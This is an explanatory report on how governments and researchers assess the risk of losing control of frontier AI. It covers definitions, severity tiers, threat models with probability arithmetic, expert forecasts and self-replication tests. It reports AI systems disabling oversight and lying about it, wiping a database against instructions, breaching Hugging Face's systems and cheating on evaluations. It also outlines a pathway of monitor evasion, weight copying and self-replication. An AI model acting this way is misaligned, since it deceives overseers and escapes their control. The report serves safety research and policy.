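# How governments assess the risk of losing control of frontier AI

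## What loss of control means and which governments assess it

Researchers and officials use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control, with no clear path to regaining it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early days of computing, but governments have taken it up as a practical question only recently. The United Kingdom set up an institute in November 2023 to assess frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and several other countries followed.

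Loss of control has never happened on a catastrophic scale, so these institutes can't estimate its risk by counting past cases, as officials can with plane crashes. They must reason from laboratory tests, smaller incidents and arguments about what a more capable system might do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement that participants from 13 countries met to work on in May 2026, describes the assessment of this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

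A government that imposes safeguards early may find that they are unnecessary or useless, but one that waits for clear evidence may act too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 national governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma."

### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Singapore Consensus uses the older wording from the Report's 2025 edition, "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording includes cases where people could regain control only at extreme cost, which the older wording left in doubt.

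*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible, because the two cases call for different preparations. A government can still plan for an extremely costly recovery, but if recovery is impossible, the outcome is locked in indefinitely. That outcome could be extinction or a lasting marginalisation of humanity.

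People can also lose control in two ways. In the first, usually called passive, they give it up as competition and growing trust lead companies and public bodies to delegate more and more important decisions to AI systems, until human control is mostly nominal. In the second, called active, an AI system itself undermines control, for instance by evading its monitors or resisting shutdown. The Singapore Consensus covers both, and adds that people might choose to release highly autonomous systems that nobody can control afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report* confines its chapter on loss of control to the active route. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is narrower still, considering only AI systems that seek power.

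The narrowing is understandable, because a laboratory can simulate the active route. An evaluator can give a model a monitoring program and watch whether the model disables it, but no test of a single model can show how much a ministry or a bank has come to depend on AI. Test results therefore reveal little about the passive route, which may be no less likely.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, defines loss of control much more broadly, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, observe that on this definition loss of control arguably happens already. For example, a user cannot reliably direct a model that cheats to get a high score on a test. Such cheating does not count as loss of control under the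 *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because the user can easily take back control.

Some researchers think the deeper problem is the word "control" itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that existing work often doesn't explain what being in control consists of, and so what exactly people would lose. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could reveal early cases, called the term "poorly defined to date". This matters to governments because an official who reports a "loss of control event" could mean either a chatbot that slipped past a filter or the start of a catastrophe.

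### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Stix and colleagues propose sorting events into three degrees based on their severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. An AI coding system that wiped a live production database, after explicit instructions to change nothing, fits here.
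- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible. Electricity blackouts that an AI system sets off across the United States would be an example.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The example is human extinction.

The boundaries come from a review of 130 publications. The team found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or consensus definitions of loss of control, and 12 of these were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. It then converted the damage into a score from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

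score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale corresponds to $550 trillion, and each tenfold rise in damage adds just under seven points. Deviation ends at about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. That figure is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion loss at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

The scheme gives officials a vocabulary, but its dollar estimates are rough. The scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so the team used the same figure for both measures. Every scenario therefore scores the same on each, and the graph cannot distinguish a terrible event that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can stop. No scenario from the literature qualifies as deviation, the lowest degree, because even the cheapest of the 12 costs $30 billion,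 far above the limit. The team also left out human disempowerment because its course is so uncertain, and a permanent loss of control that people survive has no obvious place in the scheme.

Even so, the degrees help to show the problem governments face, which is that most of the events they can observe are deviations, while they fear events of the other two degrees. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that each degree needs its own legal obligations and emergency plans, since treating them alike risks overreacting to small failures and neglecting large ones.

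### Capability, propensity and deployment

The *International AI Safety Report* names three conditions that must all be met for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how often it behaves in a certain way without being told to. One experiment in the Report shows how easily the two are confused. Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. This is good evidence that those models could disable such a mechanism, but weak evidence of what they would do under ordinary instructions, because the instruction in the experiment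 was so forceful.

A model that lacks the necessary capabilities poses little risk of loss of control, however it tends to behave. Once it has them, safety depends on that behaviour and on the conditions in which the model operates. The propensity that concerns researchers most is misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers, users or society intend. Someone could also deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control. Stix and colleagues add that a well-aligned system could still malfunction.

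Deployment is the third condition, and here the difference between a model and an agent matters. A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The same model can sit behind a customer-service chat window or run as an agent that rents servers and executes code, and only the agent has much chance to copy itself somewhere else. The *International AI Safety Report* lists three features of a deployment that bear on the danger:

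- how critical the systems are that the AI touches, such as power grids or financial systems;
- what access it has, for example to the internet or to cloud computing;
- what permissions it holds, such as authority to make payments or open accounts.

Stix and colleagues argue that governments should start with these outside factors, because knowledge of capabilities and propensities is too immature to base governance on, while a deployer can already decide which permissions an agent gets. The approach's weakness is that it relies on deployers to restrain themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that competition may push them to grant more access and spend less on safeguards.

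An institute tests one version of a model, with particular tools and instructions, in an environment that the testers built. The Singapore Consensus therefore asks evaluators to record the version, the environment, the task, their criteria for success and their efforts to draw out the model's best performance, known as elicitation. Without that record, nobody can tell how far a result applies to the agent that a company eventually sells.

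A hazard is something that could cause harm, and a risk combines the severity of that harm with its likelihood. A capability test alone cannot establish either one, so it is not a full risk assessment. For example, an agent that can copy itself to a new server is a hazard, but the size of the risk depends on how often it would try, whether its deployment would let it succeed, and what would follow. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of loss of control, and the *International AI Safety Report* treats it as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

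### The UK AI Security Institute

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2025 AISI released RepliBench, a set of tests of the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. It has since published tests of whether agents can break out of a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) and whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. It has also disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

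AISI gets access to some models before their public release. Its alignment tests of November 2025, for instance, included a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Companies grant this access voluntarily. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but stress that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

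Members of Parliament see the same weakness. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published in November, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including no statutory access to models and no power to halt a deployment. The committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that anything will happen if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

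Ministers have sent mixed signals about closing these gaps. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to legislate "wherever necessary". The government would consider amending a cybersecurity bill to protect essential services from loss of control, and look at how to identify and report near misses. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that if Britain regulated alone it might lose access to technology from abroad. The argument has some force, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. It also implies that AISI's access depends on companies that Britain is reluctant to upset.

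### The US centre

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's work with companies grew out of voluntary commitments they made under President Biden. In 2024 it tested models jointly with AISI before their release, and in July 2026 the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities.

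The centre had since stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke that ABC News ran on November 8. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was filling in. Members of Congress had started asking in August why the reports had stopped. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

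Burke also reported that the White House was gaining influence over the centre, whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials told Burke this anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being close to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

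The story gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to spot one because they check an institute mainly by reading what it publishes. When an institute publishes a test, other researchers can question the method, and Congress can compare the result with what the company said about its own model. When two governments publish results on the same model, each also provides some check on the other. While CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders must take its judgements on trust, and they lose the closest comparison for AISI's published results.

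### The EU AI Office

The European Union is the only authority here with binding powers over the developers of frontier models. The duties of providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya 高雅, 2026), a Chinese report on the change, lists the powers by article of the AI Act. The EU AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), and order corrective measures, which can include taking a model off the market (Article 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

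The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names loss of control among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The AI Act also applies to providers outside Europe that sell into the European market, so the EU has taken the step that Reynolds rejects for Britain.

The EU AI Office needs staff to use its legal powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* considers whether the office can do its job, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The office has started gently. A Commission official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as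 Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* promised "constructive dialogue" with providers. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

An episode from July shows why those requests matter. Two OpenAI models in a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

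### Other governments and the international network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten countries besides the UK. People from the institutes of the UK, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, the EU AI Office and France's INESIA contributed to the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which already had a section on assessing loss of control. They all took part as individuals, so their contributions do not commit their governments. Canada and Australia have partnerships with AISI, and the Australian agreement of May 2026 covers shared research and good practice in evaluation.

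China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 names loss of control among the dangers of AI. Chinese scientists also helped shape both editions of the Singapore Consensus, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University served on their steering groups. The Consensus is therefore one of the few documents in which researchers from China, the United States and Europe have agreed on how to describe the problem.

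The table separates published tests from documents that only name the risk. If an entry lists only such documents, the body may still have tests of its own.

| Body | Public record on loss of control | Type of record |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of replication, sandbox escape, sabotage and unsanctioned attacks | Published tests |
| CAISSI, United States | Joint tests with AISI, including one of cyber capabilities | Published tests of related capabilities; publication since halted |
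| EU AI Office | Enforces rules that list the risk | Names the risk in regulation |
| Institutes of Singapore, Japan and South Korea | Staff contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus | Names the risk, through individual experts |
| Institutes of Canada and Australia | Partnerships with AISI | Cooperation on AI safety and evaluation |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Names the risk in a governance framework |

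Institutes compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice in evaluation. Common methods make it easier to compare results across countries, but they do not give any institute access to a model that a company does not want to share.

Some of that reluctance has a technical remedy. Companies worry that outside testers will expose their trade secrets, and testers worry that companies will tune a model to the test. The Singapore Consensus describes secure facilities that could ease both fears by keeping the model's internal parameters hidden from the testers and the exact tests hidden from the company. Researchers already know how to build much of this, but current practice falls well short of what is possible.

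## Threat models and expert estimates

To decide what to look for when testing a model for loss of control, an institute starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about and what each step requires. Engineers in nuclear safety and aviation routinely use this method to analyse accidents that have not happened yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that similar methods were crucial in the debates over smoking and ozone depletion, but that few people use them for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

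A simple threat model for the active route has four conditions: an AI system pursues a goal that nobody intended, it has the capability to act on that goal, it gets the access it needs, and nobody stops it in time. The first three correspond to propensity, capability and deployment, and the fourth adds a failure of human oversight.

### One pathway from start to finish

Suppose an AI company trains an agent to repair software and rewards it whenever a set of automatic checks passes. The company wants working software, but the reward depends on the checks, so the agent may learn to make them pass by any means. Researchers call this goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, without making it more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong goal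 when the reward is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

These experiments show that unintended goals arise in training. For the threat model, an institute would also need to know how often a frontier model pursues such a goal without being told to, and whether the goal persists across tasks.

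To threaten human control, an AI agent would have to do more than cheat on a software check. It would have to recognise that engineers might retrain it or shut it down, conceal its work from their monitors, carry out a plan over days or weeks, and perhaps keep a copy of itself running elsewhere. Institutes can test these abilities one at a time, as they do with self-replication. They also need evidence that an agent can combine them in the right order, outside the laboratory, while people try to stop it.

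The company may give the agent this access. An agent that repairs software has to run code, and letting it rent servers as well is convenient. Otherwise, the agent could steal a password, persuade an employee to help, or pay for servers itself. The Singapore Consensus cites the projects Conway and Moltbook as evidence that agents can already earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. The best evidence for this step would be companies' records of which permissions they give their agents and which systems those agents access, but companies keep much of what they know about their systems private.

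Finally, people have to fail to stop the agent. A monitor might miss its activity, staff might mistake an alarm for a software fault, or they might react only once copies are running on machines they can't find. Evidence on this condition would come from trials that test monitors against agents instructed to evade them, and from timed shutdown drills. If all four conditions hold, regaining control could become extremely difficult or impossible.

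People could also lose control of AI because of a malfunction rather than a misaligned goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that enough disruption from AI could make people lose control even if no AI system gained it. A probability for the misaligned-goal pathway alone would therefore be a minimum for the whole risk.

### Combining the probabilities

Call the unintended goal G, the capability C, the access A, and the failure to stop the agent N. The probability of the whole pathway is

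P(G and C and A and N) = P(G) × P(C | G) × P(A | G, C) × P(N | G, C, A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The last term is the probability that nobody stops an agent in time, given that it already has an unintended goal, the capability to act on it and the access it needs. Such an agent is much harder to stop than an average one.

It is tempting to estimate each condition separately and multiply the results, but this goes wrong when the conditions have a common cause. Suppose there are three conditions, and that each has a probability of 0.1 in half of the plausible worlds and 0.5 in the other half. Within any one world, the conditions are independent. Each condition then has an average probability of 0.3, and multiplying the averages gives

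0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

In the safer worlds, however, the joint probability is 0.1³, or 0.001, and in the more dangerous worlds it is 0.5³, or 0.125. The true joint probability is the average of those two figures:

(0.001 + 0.125) ÷ 2 = 0.063

The shortcut of multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities understates the risk by more than half, because those probabilities rise together. The conditional formula accounts for this. Any one condition has a probability of 0.3, but if it holds, we are probably in one of the dangerous worlds, so the probability of a second rises to 0.433. If both hold, the probability of the third is 0.485, and the probability of all three is the product, 0.063. The error grows as conditions are added. With a fourth of the same kind, the shortcut gives 0.008, while the true figure is 0.031, almost four times as high.

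There are good reasons to expect the conditions for loss of control to become more likely together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they get during training. A more capable agent is also better able to evade a monitor, and it is more useful, so companies have more reason to give it access. Competition between companies may widen access and weaken safeguards at the same time. Such correlations would be a problem for any scheme that multiplies separate measurements, including a loss-of-control score that researchers at Tsinghua University have proposed.

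Dependence between the conditions can also lower their joint probability. If alarming test results lead a company to withdraw permissions, the models with the worst goals will have the least access. Suppose that in half of the possible worlds an unintended goal has a probability of 0.5 and sufficient access has a probability of 0.1, and that in the other half these figures are swapped. Each condition has an average probability of 0.3, and multiplying the averages gives 0.09, but the true joint probability is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. An analyst therefore has to know how the conditions are linked before correcting for the link.

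Any such figure also needs a unit, such as per run, per year or per century, because decision-makers can't use it without one. For example, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per run has about a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a million independent runs.

### What the official assessments conclude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not estimate any of these probabilities. It concluded in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents still lost track of their progress on long tasks, and they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. The Report also found that the length of task agents could handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.7 in the ten months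 after publication, so a finding that models can't yet do something goes out of date quickly.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus repeats that current capabilities are insufficient, but it cites the Report for this, so it is not a second measurement.

A more worrying update came from the United Nations in September. The UN General Assembly had set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, whose preliminary report found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to the news outlet Rudaw. The panel then examined the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, whose summary calls the breach one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came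 Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio lists what amount to the first three conditions of the threat model and says that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory."

People did stop the activity, so the fourth condition was not met. The panel also defines loss of control more loosely than the Report does, counting any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if they could recover without much difficulty. The incident is good evidence that the other three conditions can occur together outside a planned experiment, but weaker evidence about a catastrophe, which would require a far more capable agent and a much worse failure to respond. The brief gives no probability or date for severe loss of control and says that no reliable estimate exists.

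Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel, so the two are not fully independent opinions.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

In one of the largest surveys of expert estimates, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

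The survey also included other versions of the question. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as serious as human extinction. If 51.4 percent of the answers to one version were 10 percent or higher, the median for that version was at least 10 percent, double the median for the question quoted above. Such sensitivity to wording would suggest that the experts did not have settled estimates.

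Estimates depend even more on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the question. The mean answer was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried about AI risk already, and the wording and date of the question also differed.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, surveys experts repeatedly. It also asks members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The panel is fairly broad. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from think tanks. The ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting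 Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. These are the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
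| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. These estimates don't measure the risk of losing control specifically, because the question covers any catastrophe that AI directly causes, including one in which people use AI as a weapon, and excludes a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

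The panel thinks smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires people to lose control of an AI system.

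Median forecasts leave out a good deal of uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the questions in their data, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts agreed.

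Very different figures come from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, some from the British and Korean institutes. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the mean estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10 percent, assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate was still above 5 percent for all 24.

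Most of the apparent conflict with LEAP comes from the definition of catastrophe. The MIT survey's examples are a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms, while LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths. The MIT survey also reports means, which a few high answers can raise. It has no separate category for loss of control. One category covers AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, another covers the dangerous capabilities AI would need to do so, and a third covers the gradual surrender of decisions to AI.

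This overlap affects estimates of the total risk. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. But a single AI-assisted cyberattack could count as a dangerous capability, as a weapon and as a result of competition between developers. Treating these overlapping risks as independent makes the total too high.

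Estimates can also agree without being accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the extinction question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. Almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Since developers train these models on much of the same text, the agreement probably reflects what people have written about the risk more than any independent judgement of it.

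### The premise behind the disagreement

Some experts who think the catastrophic risk is negligible argue that AI systems will never have the abilities that loss of control requires. Others accept that future systems may be very capable, but expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour. Some of the LEAP forecasters argued that smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into imposing protections before a catastrophe on LEAP's scale could happen.

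Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a different objection in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They offer no probability, but they think the UN panel misread the Hugging Face breach. In their view, the system did what it was built to do, because its developers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced norms weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical result. They favor corporate liability and careful security engineering as the response. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of its motives, since the text reflects only what is plausible given its training data and context.

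The warning is useful for estimating how often models pursue unintended goals. But the threat model does not require an agent to have motives, only behaviour that nobody intended and that persists when people try to prevent it. The UN brief says it uses words such as "goal" in a similar sense. If bad engineering caused the breach, then bad engineering is one way those conditions can arise. The argument is more relevant to who should pay and what they should fix than to whether a more capable agent could do more damage.

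Stix and colleagues argue that the risk is high but don't give a number. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into critical settings with increasingly broad permissions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause loss of control. A single misaligned system or malfunction could then cause it. Nobody could rule out malfunctions in advance, even if researchers solved alignment, so Stix and colleagues think society is highly likely to face a loss of control threat at some point.

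This argument is persuasive largely because it sets no time limit. A constant risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a century. The authors think governments could hold off the danger indefinitely with emergency plans, limits on deployment and strict monitoring. So their conclusion supports preparation but gives governments little information about the next five years.

In a speech at the UN Security Council in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio argued that the danger is already visible. He said that AI agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating, and that the companies building them offer "no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admit.

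The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the dispute to different expectations about capabilities, propensities and deployment. But people who agree that AI will become very capable disagree mainly about the last condition in the threat model, whether people will notice and stop a dangerous system in time. Optimists expect to see warning signs of serious failures while the problems are still small enough to fix. Pessimists expect capable systems to get better at hiding their failures, so a period without visible failures could mean either that the systems are safe or that monitoring has stopped working. The Hugging Face breach fits both views, because people stopped it, but only after the agents had compromised parts of two companies' systems.

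### How governments can use the estimates

Threat models are most useful for deciding which tests to build. In the example with three conditions, an institute that knows only the averages faces a joint probability of 6.3 percent. Learning which half of the worlds it was in would change that figure to either 0.1 or 12.5 percent, so a test that distinguishes the two halves is more useful than a slightly better estimate of any one average. For loss of control, a strong candidate is a test of whether monitors catch fewer violations as models become more capable, because it would show whether the conditions rise together.

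Expert forecasts can show which assumptions matter most. LEAP's figures depend heavily on the pace of AI progress, so a government deciding how worried to be should watch that pace closely. The written reasons behind a forecast may be more useful than the number. For example, if a forecaster expects warning events to prompt new protections, officials can check what governments and companies did after the last such event.

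None of these methods gives a calibrated probability. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten, and checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. There are no such outcomes for catastrophic loss of control. LEAP's short-term questions will eventually build up a record, but they can be hard to score. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. Even a good record on questions like this wouldn't show that the same people can judge an unprecedented event.

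A rough estimate can be enough to act on. The MIT researchers argue that under most established risk frameworks, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and require safeguards. Their figure could be several times too high, but whether that matters depends on the decision. A government that would fund shutdown drills whether the risk was 1 percent or 10 percent does not need to know which figure is right. A government deciding whether to keep a valuable model off the market may need a much better estimate than any survey can provide.

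## Tests of the capabilities that loss of control would require

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. Institutes usually test the steps of a threat model one at a time, because a realistic test of all the steps together is hard to build and could be dangerous. The most detailed public example for loss of control is RepliBench, AISI's set of self-replication tests.

### From a threat model to a score

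AISI's April 2025 post *RepliBench* introduced tests of the capabilities needed for self-replication. The designers chose the tests by adapting fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from a failure and works backwards through everything it requires. They kept breaking self-replication down until each branch ended in a task an agent could attempt on a computer.

One branch ends with the agent opening a cloud computing account on Amazon Web Services, which includes passing email and text-message checks that the designers simulate. The testers connect the model to tools, such as a command line, and run it in a sandbox. They need a result they can check, such as whether the account exists at the end, because they would disagree about what counts as success on a vaguer task, such as "become hard to shut down".

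Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers run each task several times. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025, they usually made ten attempts per model. AISI works out a success rate for each task, averages the rates, and calculates the standard error of that average:

standard error = standard deviation of the task success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

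If a test has 11 tasks whose success rates have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the standard error of the average success rate is about 11 points. Chance could easily explain a five-point gap between two models, but a 55-point gap would be hard to explain that way.

Evaluators also need something to compare a success rate with. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, from novice level to expert level, which means at least ten years in the field. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete any expert task. It also compares tasks by how long they take a person, which makes it possible to follow progress over several years.

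Finally, evaluators have to check what happened during the tests, because scores can be too low or too high. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI researchers reviewed 6,390 records of agents' activity in tests and found refusals and faults in tool use, which lower a score without showing that the model lacked the ability. Cheating can raise a score. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass doesn't always mean that a model has the skill being tested.

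### What RepliBench found

RepliBench has 20 evaluations in four domains. The first domain concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it.

| Domain | Example task | Performance of the best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against more realistic defences |
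| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, or pass an identity check with a fabricated ID | Good with cloud providers and cryptocurrency; failed the identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on another machine that can then copy itself | Weak |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Weak |

In the first round of tests, AISI ran seven frontier models. The best scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. These scores are "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p,

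pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model therefore reaches 50 percent even if only about 7 percent of its attempts succeed. Whether that is enough depends on the step. An agent can fill in a sign-up form wrongly nine times with little consequence, but if it sets off an alarm while copying its own weights, it may not get a second attempt.

The Trends Report instead uses the average success rate, a stricter measure, and covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on those 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 percent.

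That is a steep rise, but an average success rate of 60 percent doesn't mean an agent has a 60 percent chance of replicating, because it would have to complete several steps in sequence while remaining undetected. If there are four independent steps and it succeeds at each one 60 percent of the time, it completes all four in 13 percent of attempts. If its success rates are instead 95, 95, 45 and 5 percent, the average is still 60 percent, but it completes all four in 2 percent of attempts.

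Real models were closer to the second case. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at simplified versions of the early steps, which were getting money and computing power. They struggled with the later steps of copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them. A government should therefore pay most attention to the steps that models are worst at. A jump in scores for keeping access would be more worrying than the same jump in scores for opening accounts.

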